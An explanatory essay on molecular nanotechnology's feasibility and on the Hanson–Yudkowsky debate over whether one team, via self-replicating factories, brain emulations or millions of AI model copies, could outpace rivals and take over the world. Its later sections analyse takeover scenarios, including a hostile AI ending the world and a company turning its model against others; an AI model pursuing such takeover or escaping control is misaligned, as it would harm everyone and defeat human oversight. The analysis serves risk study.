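Phoenix also suggests that enough factories for the world's population could exist within a few months, if the chemicals were easy to make. By his figures, each factory takes about 2,000 kilowatt-hours to build. Building one for each of eight billion people would use roughly half the electricity the world generates in a year, so people would have to share them or use the first factories to make solar panels.

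### Replicators loose in the environment

A microscopic self-replicating machine would need no factory or power line to destroy all life. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, called this possibility "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the living world, and asked how fast it could happen. It is better known as grey goo.

Energy and heat would limit replicators more than copying speed would. Freitas calculated that a replicator copying itself every 100 seconds could, if its doubling were uninterrupted, turn all the world's living matter into replicators in about two hours, but energy and heat make this impossible for any machine he thought likely. Ordinary rock holds too little usable energy to feed such machines, so they would have to get both their carbon and their energy from living things. Using a figure from Drexler, he estimated that building each kilogram of replicator would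 release about 100 megajoules of heat, so if too many worked at once, they would cook the living matter they fed on.

Heat would limit the machines' spread early. In the 100-second example, it becomes the limit when the replicators weigh only a thousandth of one per cent of all living matter. Even if the Earth's average temperature rose to 27°C, the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. A slower spread that added about 4°C to global warming would take about 20 months. In 2000, that was close to the rise that climate monitoring would notice at once. Faster replicators would be hotter and easier to find. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would detect every version he examined early enough for people to respond.

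This is much longer than Drexler's "matter of days", but it depends on the chemistry being inefficient. Replicators that wasted a thousandth as much energy could spread much faster without overheating. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and thought early machines probably wouldn't be much more efficient than natural enzymes, which have had billions of years to improve.

A defence needs countermeasures as well as detection. The countermeasures Freitas had in mind were themselves products of advanced nanotechnology, so somebody other than the attacker would need to have the technology. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) used this to argue against banning the research altogether. They expected a ban to fail and to slow down the responsible groups who would otherwise build the defences, so they wanted to ban only the most dangerous kinds of machine.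 Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had proposed giving up the technology, thought a worldwide nanotechnological shield would itself be so dangerous that nobody would try to deploy it.

### The 2004 revision

By then Drexler had changed his own argument. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. A nanofactory does the same work more simply and efficiently, and its fabricators would be inert if removed from it. They could not move about, feed on natural materials or evolve. Drexler had described desktop-sized manufacturing systems in his technical book *Nanosystems* in 1992, but the public still pictured free-living replicators.

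A runaway replicator would still be possible in principle, though not by accident. According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, such a machine would have to protect itself outdoors, move, carry its own instructions and digest unprepared materials as well as build copies, all in a very small body. The center added that combining these abilities would take hard work and bring almost no commercial or military benefit. Phoenix and Drexler thought governments should prohibit such machines.

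Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from strategic competition. Weapons made in nanofactories would be easier to build than grey goo and far more likely to attract investment. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, reviewed the subject in the mid-2010s and reported Phoenix's suggestion that there could be an arms race, or that one nation might use force to stop another from getting the technology. Its reviewers also worried that nanofactories could let a small group make many weapons cheaply.

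The revision removes most of the reason to fear a speck but leaves the military argument of 1986 nearly intact, since a nanofactory can still make another nanofactory. The owner would, however, have to guard a factory that is large enough to find and needs power, cooling and a supply of chemicals, so inspectors could look for it and enemies could bomb it. A rival who stole one could also use it to make more, whereas stealing an atomic bomb yields only one bomb. Open Philanthropy notes Drexler's partial remedy of designing factories that can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. That might keep weapons out of customers' hands, but it would do little to restrain the state that designs the factories.

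### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering carbon molecules called fullerenes, said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started him on his work in nanotechnology. But he came to believe that assemblers were impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of what they held.

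*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler answered that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley objected to. He said assemblers would position reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes. He wrote that the known enzymes work in water, so they can't make anything that water destroys. Living things produce a vast range of substances, but not steel, aluminium or silicon crystals. Smalley argued that Drexler's machines would be limited to roughly what biology can make unless they worked without water, which would require a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries. He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

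Drexler replied that nanofactories would contain neither enzymes nor living cells. Molecules in ordinary chemistry drift about in a liquid until they collide. Drexler proposed using conveyors and positioning devices to bring them together at the right place and angle, which he called machine-phase chemistry. The devices would also keep the molecules away from anything else they might react with, to prevent unwanted reactions, most of which happen when the wrong molecules meet. He expected well-chosen reactions to run a million times a second, almost without error.

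Smalley's best objection, made in his last letter, was that pushing two molecules together will certainly cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. Drexler had said that engineers could avoid unwanted reactions by choosing other conditions or products. Smalley had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work. He also said that an assembler could not be built, which he had not shown. Drexler could not point to any reaction of the kind he needed that anyone had carried out.

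Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who moves atoms in his work, criticized both Smalley and Drexler. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes his view that Smalley raised some important criticisms but misunderstood key parts of the idea. Moriarty thought Drexler had chosen his main example, diamond-like carbon, carefully and cleverly, but could not see why anyone claimed that the same methods would extend to nearly all other materials. If he is right, a nanofactory would be a remarkable machine for making carbon products, but Drexler's argument that it could build almost anything would be much weaker.

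The physicist Richard Jones argues against Drexler's approach on his blog, Soft Machines. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he says that *Nanosystems* has no obvious errors and that its proposals don't obviously break any physical law. His doubts are about engineering. At this scale, surfaces attract each other strongly, and Brownian motion, the constant jostling of molecules, shakes everything. Rigid gears and bearings might work in a vacuum near absolute zero, but Jones thinks their proponents seriously underestimate the problems in ordinary conditions. Many essential parts in the book are also "black boxes", with a function but no worked-out design. Proponents also disagree about how to begin. Drexler prefers to start with proteins and other soft biological materials, while Freitas and Merkle would build diamond structures directly.

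In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) responded to a later article by Jones by calling several of his difficulties well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers". Jones might accept that wording, since his claim was that the work would be very much harder than they thought. A long enough list of research challenges would block the work in practice, just as a single impossibility would.

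Official reviews did not settle whether molecular assemblers were possible. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a guide to what future factories could do. It said nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems, and recommended funding experiments. Drexler welcomed the report as the first informed judgement in 20 years. Britain's Royal Society dismissed the idea, saying it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, though it spent only a couple of pages on the question.

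Open Philanthropy interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and the scientist Adam Marblestone, and found no scientific consensus. Most of them thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix believed that a version able to change society significantly might be possible within a decade, given a lot of money and agreement on how to proceed. The other three thought it was further off. They agreed that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised, unless a government ran a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. If they are right, rivals would also see an assembler coming, and would probably be prepared by the time the first state had one.

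### What laboratories can do in 2026

Around 2005, in a comment below the Soft Machines article, Moriarty wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated any of the chemical steps described in *Nanosystems*, and he knew of no group that was trying. Scientists had been moving single atoms since 1989, when IBM researchers used them to spell the company's name, but arranging atoms on a surface is easier than building a bonded structure piece by piece.

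In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported that they could put pairs of carbon atoms at chosen places on silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They use a variant of the scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can sense and move single atoms. Each of their tools is a molecule with two spare carbon atoms at its end. They bring the tool to a prepared spot on the silicon, where the two atoms bond to the surface. When they withdraw the tool, its bond to the two atoms breaks.

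Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) describes this as a way around the sticky-fingers problem, and for this reaction it is. The tool never has to grip the carbon and let go, because the silicon pulls on the carbon harder than the tool does. The team also joined new carbon to carbon already in place and made a previously unreported four-carbon structure. Damian Allis, a chemist at the company who had worked on the theory for more than 22 years, suggested that the controversy over feasibility might be over.

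In June a second paper from the company, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), described using molecular tools not only to add carbon to a clean crystal but also to remove silicon atoms from it. Building requires both operations, and together they produced a range of carbon and silicon structures that were new to chemistry.

These results prove that mechanical positioning can do precise chemistry without water, which Smalley had denied. They provide much less evidence about his later objection that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, because researchers have only just begun that list. Jones's worries about heat and vibration also remain, since the May experiments took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

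The largest pattern in the May experiments is an X of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, while a single robot arm in one of Drexler's designs has four million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls. Cowie and colleagues write that many realistic devices would also have to be built upwards from the surface, which requires reliable placement and repeated chemical operations on the same structure. They did not use this process to make any part of their microscope, and nothing in the experiment copies itself.

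Elsewhere, molecular engineering has gone in another direction. *Nanotechnology* (1995), a page of notes by someone once convinced by *Engines of Creation*, observes in a July 2026 addition that even people inspired by Drexler ended up with technologies that are wet, random and chemical. Chemists can fold DNA into precise shapes, and the particles that carried the genetic material in some covid vaccines assembled themselves, but none of these technologies is a general-purpose factory.

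AI is most likely to have made a difference in protein design, because Drexler's original route began with proteins. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* explains that his 1981 paper proposed starting with the molecular machines in living cells and gradually making them more machine-like. The ribosome clearly showed that such machines can work. Designing a protein from scratch was then little more than an idea, but by 2006 it took weeks, according to Drexler. AI has since made it much faster and more reliable. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker, for designing proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, for an AI system that predicts their shapes.

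AI-designed proteins help with the beginning of Drexler's route. Engineers can now order parts with a chosen shape that bind to a chosen target, and use them to hold other molecules in position. The later step is harder, because soft machines that work in water have to build stiff machines that work outside it. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he was sceptical anyone could do this. No one has yet done it with AI-designed proteins. The advances of 2026 came from the other route, which uses microscopes and hard crystals and which Moriarty had preferred.

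Jones has also asked whether far more capable AI would solve the problem outright. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, written about twenty years after the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted full molecular nanotechnology by around 2025, he considers three explanations for the slow progress. A hostile scientific establishment may have blocked the work, the work may have been harder in practice than its supporters expected, or rigid machinery may be the wrong idea for a warm, wet environment where molecules constantly jostle. He rejects the first explanation, partly because American quarrels would not have stopped China. If the idea is wrong, he writes, it is not clear that AI will help.

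If the practical explanation is right, AI could help more than Jones allows. A large number of tireless, expert AI researchers might work through a long list of chemical and engineering problems, and they could search for new tools and reactions much faster than a small company in Ottawa. But they would still have to build the first assembler with existing equipment. A microscope that placed one carbon pair every second without error would need more than a year to build the simplest assembler that Freitas considered, which has about 70 million atoms. A solid block the size of Phoenix's fabricator would take 22 years. Even with a perfect design, an AI would have to find a faster method before any doubling could start, perhaps by running many microscopes at once or by getting large pieces to assemble themselves in solution.

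## Rival teams racing to nanotechnology or brain emulation

If outsiders can see an assembler coming, several groups may be close to building one at the same time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about what would happen next. In late 2008 they debated on their shared blog whether one small team could outgrow the rest of the world, and they debated it again before an audience in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts, along with contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" means a very rapid burst of self-improvement. Most of the debate is about AI, but Yudkowsky also worked through nanotechnology, which he considered a simpler and less worrying case.

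### A week's lead

In "Total Nano Domination", a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky imagines a hundred groups working on self-replicating machines, one of which succeeds a week before the others. He rejects the conclusion that this group could take over the world, though it is tempting because the group's machines would have a week to multiply unopposed.

Suppose the second group builds its first machine a week after the leader. The table shows what the leader has by then if each machine is the size of one of Phoenix's fabricators.

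| Doubling time | Doublings in a week | Leader's machines | Their total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 | 2 | Too little to see |
| 1 day | 7 | 128 | Too little to see |
| 3 hours | 56 | 72 million billion | 2 kilograms |
| 1 hour | 168 | Material runs out first | Would exceed the Earth's |

If machines double daily, a team with a one-week lead has 128 times as many as its rival for as long as both keep growing. But for most of that time, both have almost nothing. The leader reaches a thousand tonnes after 75 days, when the rival has about eight tonnes, and the rival reaches a thousand tonnes a week later. If the leader stops growing because it runs short of electricity or chemicals, the rival can catch up within a week. The leader therefore has only a few days to use its advantage.

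If the leader's machines double every hour, they will weigh a thousand tonnes after about three days, four days before the rival has its first machine. They could not keep doubling that fast for a week, because they would outweigh the Earth before the end of the sixth day. Yudkowsky cites Freitas on replicators that could cover the planet in two days, although Freitas thought heat would make the likely kinds take months.

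Yudkowsky first objects that replicators are not weapons. To take over the world, their owner would also need fusion bombs, microscopic surveillance devices or some other means of governing people, and engineers would have to design and debug all of it. He thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* was properly cautious except about debugging, because it assumed that a broken part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of them to make computers do what people want. A week would be enough only if someone had already finished and tested the weapon designs. Drexler had proposed designing products before the first assembler existed, so a government that had spent years on this might have much of the work done, though its rivals could have prepared in the same way.

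He also points out that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 25, 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If 25 countries are racing and sharing some of their results, none of them suddenly achieves self-replication. By the time one country's machines can copy themselves from prepared chemicals, others are already building some machines on assembly lines.

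This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the last one per cent matters more than all the rest. Suppose one country's machines can make every part of themselves except one chip, and an outside factory supplies 1,000 chips a day. That country can add 1,000 machines a day. A rival whose machines also make the chip can start with a single machine, double daily and overtake the first country in two weeks. After 30 days the rival has about a billion machines and the first country has 30,000. The first country could protect itself by storing chips beforehand, since a million chips would let it double at full speed until it had a million machines, but it would also have to learn to make the chip within a few weeks.

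Yudkowsky expects existing weapons to keep their value for a time, because other countries' nuclear missiles would deter an attack by a country with crude nanotechnology. But he wonders what would happen to deterrence if American and Russian intelligence each reported that the other country was a year away from self-replicating machines. A government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack while it still has one, so the danger could begin before anyone has built such a machine.

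Yudkowsky concludes that nanotechnology might well arrive gradually, without any country gaining a sudden advantage. His main reason is that design would remain difficult even if manufacturing became easy.

### Fifty minutes' lead

Yudkowsky then supposes that nanotechnology has arrived in this gradual way and that many countries have it. They race to develop brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain that thinks as the original did. One country is a day ahead of the rest in producing emulated researchers who can do useful work. The other countries' emulations still have seizures and memory faults.

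The first researchers run on computers built with nanotechnology and think 10,000 times as fast as people. An hour is a little over a year for them, and a day is 27 years. In the first hour they might raise their speed to 100,000 times that of a person, which would make the next hour last 11 years.

In a tighter version of the race, every country already has emulations running at 10,000 times human speed, and a lead of less than an hour could become a large advantage even if no rival makes a mistake. One country finds a way to make its emulations 50 per cent faster, and its rivals find it fifty minutes later. Fifty minutes is nearly a year at 10,000 times human speed, and in that time the leader's emulated researchers might find two more improvements of the same size. They would then be thinking 2.25 times as fast as their rivals, who would have only the first improvement.

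How much a lead matters depends on how fast the computers are. Yudkowsky accepts that if emulation came before nanotechnology, the first emulations might run at a hundredth of human speed. A one-day lead would then give an emulation time for about 14 minutes of human thought.

During their fifty-minute lead, these researchers could rewrite software but could not build new hardware. Phoenix's nanofactory needs three hours for one production cycle, which would feel to them like more than three years. Hanson asked whether the scenario relied on rapid local production. Yudkowsky replied that the computers would already be there, and guessed that a cubic metre of them, using about a megawatt, would run a great many emulations. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a megawatt could power 50,000 brains. If emulations were only as efficient as brains, and needed power in proportion to their speed,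 a megawatt would run only five researchers at 10,000 times human speed. Yudkowsky was therefore assuming computers far more efficient than brains.

Experiments would slow the researchers down too. If waiting for physical tests takes up one per cent of a research project's time, thinking 10,000 times as fast makes the whole project only about 99 times as fast. Fifty minutes would then equal about three and a half days of ordinary research. Improving emulation software might need few physical tests, which makes it a favourable example for Yudkowsky, but developing weapons would need many more.

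Yudkowsky used this scenario to illustrate a more general claim about races, and did not expect any of it to happen. He thought someone with such powerful computers would more likely use them to create a hostile AI by brute force, and that the world would end soon afterwards.

### Why self-sufficiency makes a race unstable

The claim is that races become less stable as each project relies less on outside supplies and research. A team's improvements speed up only the work it does itself. If a company produces one per cent of the progress it uses and buys or copies the rest, a 50 per cent improvement in its own research raises its overall rate of progress by half a per cent. After ten such improvements, it is about 57 per cent faster than at the start, while a team that produced all of its own progress would be 58 times as fast.

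Hanson had already asked what it would take to believe in "UberTool", an imaginary company that plans to improve its tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep going in private until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson concludes that a few brilliant insights are not enough, because tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

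Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but his reason does not rule out someone else doing so. Engelbart's team depended on other companies for chips and electricity and could not improve either. Better software also did little for the hardest part of the work, which was having good ideas. A word processor saves a writer from retyping a page but doesn't supply a better argument. A tool that was itself a mind could take over the work outsiders had been doing, and its improvements would feed back into nearly everything it used.

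He makes the same point about supplies by imagining machines sent back in time. A government that received a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because it would have no factories to make more. A government that received an advanced nanofactory, along with designs for power generators and surveillance devices, might succeed, because it would not be limited by a shortage of factories.

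Self-sufficiency also shortens the time between a discovery and its use. Today, announcing a battery 50 per cent better than existing ones changes little, because someone has to build a factory and many such inventions prove too expensive to make. If every army had nanofactories, a rival might put the battery into all its weapons within minutes. Yudkowsky thinks laboratory results could then set off international crises.

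A race is unstable if small leads tend to grow. Instability alone doesn't determine who will be ahead, whether the leader will use the advantage, or whether something else will keep the competitors level. Yudkowsky allows that they might stay level if they traded all their improvements, or if each got most of its research from the others. He thinks such a world could be stable, but only with stronger forces holding it together than today's world has.

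In a comment to Hanson, he goes further and writes that these technologies are naturally winner-take-all unless people make a special effort to prevent it. The argument about instability doesn't prove this, because a leader with a growing advantage may still have rivals with nuclear weapons, and they may act before the advantage becomes decisive.

### Hanson's many small steps

In *Tech in Far View*, Hanson argues that future technologies look like single steps only because distance hides the detail. His main example is Ferdinand Verbiest's steam vehicle of 1672. Better cars later gave some countries an occasional advantage, but never an overwhelming one. Hanson says much the same of rockets, radios, lasers and computers. A country's general wealth and technical ability usually explained its successes better than its lead in any one invention.

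He expects nanotechnology to develop in the same way, starting from the ribosome. Later assemblers would use more materials, form more kinds of chemical bonds and build larger objects more reliably, and each would make one more class of goods cheap. A team's power also depends on dozens of things, including natural resources, capital, data, skills and standards, and a small team is unlikely to leap ahead in enough of them at once.

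Cars are a weak test of Yudkowsky's claim because a car cannot make another car. Every technology on Hanson's list depends on long supply chains, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a takeover under those conditions either. The list also omits the atomic bomb, which arrived on a particular day and was vastly more powerful than any earlier weapon, though the stockpile and the means of delivering it developed gradually.

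Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) had already challenged the idea that anyone would build a self-sufficient project. Hanson argues that people became rich by specialising and trading, and that futurists forget this because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. By his figures, manufacturing accounted for about 15 per cent of the economy's output, and the machinery for it about 5 per cent. Control over atoms would by itself make only the machinery cheap. A factory that could make anything unaided would also have to automate quality control, waste management and error recovery, which required much better AI than existed then. Hanson accepts that self-sufficiency is possible, but thinks people will seldom choose it, because a group that trades with the world can do more than an isolated one.

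The years since have given each man some support. Hanson predicted that software would collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for human in conversation. Today's language models show that this was wrong. But those models, though general, are not self-sufficient, because they depend on chips, electricity and written text from all over the world. In 2008 Yudkowsky observed that ordinary computers did their own hard calculations, although sending data elsewhere was very cheap. Today phones and laptops routinely send such work to distant data centres.

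Hanson's economic argument applies best to companies. A government that wants a military advantage may spend heavily on self-sufficiency, as the United States did when it built its own plutonium and uranium plants during World War II. It may also be willing to give up trade for a few years.

### Early humans, farmers and factories

Hanson argues from history that winners have had to share more and more. The first humans displaced competing species, which could hardly copy what humans did. Farmers displaced fewer of their neighbours, who could learn to farm. Other societies copied the methods of industry, and the first industrial cities depended on trading partners, who also gained. Hanson attributes the change mainly to how easily knowledge passes between groups.

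The middle of this sequence looks weaker than it did in 2008. Ancient DNA has since shown that farming reached most of Europe with migrants from Anatolia, whose descendants largely replaced or absorbed the local hunters. The hunters could in principle have taken up farming themselves, but mostly they did not in time. The industrial countries also conquered much of Africa and Asia, even though people there could buy guns and study machines. Copying protected Germany and the United States from British domination far better than it protected India. Hanson's sequence is good evidence about nearly level competitors but poor evidence about those far behind.

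Hanson considers a takeover by a small team possible but unlikely. By his count, only three innovations in ten million years have substantially raised the rate of growth, and he expects another within a century or so. A small team might find it first. To overwhelm everyone else, it would have to keep the innovation to itself and grow quickly and secretly enough that nobody attacked while the team was still weak. Hanson says that anyone who thinks this likely should show in detail how it would work.

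### Hanson's own emulation race

Hanson also described how he thought a race to brain emulation would go. Once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most of them fail within ten years. One eventually produces a sane and cooperative emulation, probably no more than about a year before its closest competitor. At first the emulation costs more to run than a person costs to hire, so the leader works on making it cheaper while news leaks out and investors put large sums into the other projects. Regulators and customers take months or years to accept the product. The leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but no more.

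Hanson's forecast allows the leading team a surprisingly long lead of a year, while Yudkowsky's scenarios need only a day or fifty minutes. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would do 10,000 years of thinking in that year. The two men therefore do not disagree much about how close the race would be. Hanson expects little to happen during the leader's year because he thinks the first emulations would be too expensive to run quickly or in large numbers.

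Shulman objected that the leader might not sell its emulations. He doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood what they could do would leave them to a private company. A government could scan a few skilled and loyal people, make millions of copies of them, test the copies' loyalty and use saved versions to restore any that changed. Such a workforce could cooperate, and perhaps keep secrets, better than any human organisation. Hanson replied that even twins fight and that people with a common ideology split into factions. He also expected profit-seeking companies to choose people for their earning power, with little regard for loyalty, but this doesn't address Shulman's concern about governments.

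Hanson called Shulman's comments "crazy paranoid rants", and later made his complaint more carefully. He argued that any important technology can look like a weapon in a total war, and that if enough people treat it as a weapon, the war becomes real. This is a good reason to avoid provoking a race, but it is less helpful to a government with evidence that a rival is already racing.

Hanson made his largest concession in the same post. Emulation requires good brain scans, good models of brain cells and cheap computers. If cheap computers come last, emulations will replace human workers gradually as prices fall. If the cell models come last, when computing is already far cheaper than human labour, one group could suddenly gain enormous wealth. A group that believed it was in a total war might then turn its breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage. This is close to Yudkowsky's scenario,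 so much of the dispute over emulation depends on which of the three arrives last.

### Leaks and large insights

Hanson listed the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added a few of his own, but they disagreed about how strong each factor would be. The factors that matter most are how much a project makes for itself, how much rivals can learn from it, and how much a single improvement can add.

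A leak helps rivals only if it reaches them before the leader has made it obsolete. If the leader's researchers are emulations running at 10,000 times human speed, about 27 years pass for them in the day a spy takes to deliver their plans. Self-sufficiency makes a lead grow faster, but it also makes it possible to lose the entire lead in one theft. Someone who stole the plans for a chip would still need a chip factory, but an emulation is a computer file, so a thief who has the file and enough fast computers has a research team.

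In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still says that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with occasional bigger ones. He adds that academic progress, measured by how often other papers cite each paper, does not come in large lumps in any field. Citations are an imperfect guide, since an average across thousands of papers can hide the one discovery that matters to an army.

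Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence depends mostly on a small number of deep insights about how to build a mind. Part of his evidence is that evolution produced the human brain by modifying an ape's. *New report*, his announcement of a 2013 paper restating his case in economic terms, suggests that our ancestors' brains grew because extra brain was becoming more worthwhile, presumably as its wiring improved. He had also argued in the debate that human thinking has many visible flaws, so a machine could pass the human level just by correcting them. Hanson answered that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Evolution's record suggests that better minds are possible, but it doesn't show how quickly a team could find the improvements.

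Near the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky as predicting that an AI could go from unimportant to ruling the world in about a week. Hanson estimated that this would take more than sixty doublings of its abilities, far more than economists or most AI researchers would believe. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that it might take some years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that its abilities would then have to grow between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology. He said a two-year burst of improvement would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson replied that if outsiders noticed after one year, they would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

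With the corrected figure of two years instead of fifty minutes, a leader's rivals would have time to spy, copy, negotiate or attack, so the leader would need secrecy and protection as well as speed. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Germany for about that long, but not from the Soviet Union.

Hanson's later statements are mostly about timing. He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning. His *Foom update* (2022) argues that people have usually waited for concrete examples before working out how to control a new thing. Nobody in the year 1000, for example, could have planned usefully for cars. The concrete examples came sooner than he expected. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

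His description of the competitors has proved more accurate than his dates. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected in 2008 that AI projects would have little in common and share few discoveries, which would have left large gaps between them. In fact, the leading developers all started with much the same published methods and have hired one another's staff.

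## An AI company running many copies of its best model

The emulated researchers in Yudkowsky's race ran on computers that nobody has built, but AI companies already have something similar. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, and its owner can run as many copies at once as the available chips allow. When a million people use a chatbot in the same minute, they may all be using one model. The first model able to do a scientist's job could therefore give one company a very large number of scientists from the start.

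### From one model to millions of workers

Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that can afford the training can also afford to run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated how many in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He adapted his figures from a report by Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need, and assumed that the first such system would appear around 2036. Training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation spent on training would be enough to run one copy for

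10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. The company could instead run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compared this with the staff of Intel or Google, which it would exceed more than a thousandfold, and with the world's working-age population, of which it would be 5 to 10 per cent. He assumed that each copy was only about as capable as a person, because he wanted to show that numbers alone could make AI dangerous.

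Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a more recent figure in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and says this matches the size of the computing clusters planned for about 2027. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much work as Karnofsky's 300 million. Amodei also expects much better workers than Karnofsky did, with each copy smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but adds that slow equipment or software might delay its work.

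Whether either number is realistic depends on who has the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The last column compares these figures with a world total of about 16 million, the main estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

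| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90 per cent range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five together had a little under 40 per cent, or about half if companies take longer to install new chips than Epoch assumes. Much of the rest probably went to recommending posts and adverts, generating images, and running the models of smaller developers.

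An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times what Karnofsky assumed one copy would need. OpenAI could have run about 17 million copies of his human-level system if its chips had done nothing else and had worked at full speed, which chips rarely do. Karnofsky's number is much higher because he assumed an enormous training run, which would have taken all of OpenAI's chips 18 years. Amodei's "millions" is about right for the number of copies, as long as 10¹⁴ operations a second is enough for a human-level worker. Nobody knows whether it is, and we can't learn from the number of chips whether the copies will be geniuses.

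The table also shows that a company can own a model without owning the machines it runs on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, and Anthropic rents some of its computing from Google and SpaceXAI, which also compete with it. A company that tried to use its model against everyone else would depend on rivals to keep the machines running.

### What limits the copies

A company can copy a model very quickly until the copies fill its available chips. After that, the number of copies grows only as fast as the company can get more chips or reduce the computing power each copy needs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, or doubled about every six months. By comparison, the simulated fabricators in Phoenix's calculation could double every 23 minutes.

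Even this growth may not last. The industry's total computing roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than that by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies whose combined share of the world's computing starts at 20 per cent and grows by a third each year. They would have about 80 per cent within five years, and after that could grow little faster than the supply of chips. Demand already exceeds supply, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

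Electricity is another limit. The data centres OpenAI used had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares with the needs of about 1.5 million American homes. That was three times as much as a year earlier, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is more than 10 gigawatts. Growth on this scale takes new power supplies as well as new chips. A superhuman AI might design a better electrical transformer, but a company with a three-month lead could not build a power station and connect it to the grid in that time.

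A company must also decide how to use its chips. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers and the other half for research and training. It could give all of that computing power to its own AI researchers, but customers and investors pay for the chips and might object.

Letting each copy think for a long time would also be expensive. Today's best models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and usually do better when they write more. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If it spent all of that on running a million copies all year, leaving nothing for training or customers, it would have $137 a day for each copy. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and each researcher runs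 several agents at once, but the comparison suggests that a company would have to choose between running a very large number of copies and letting each one think for a long time.

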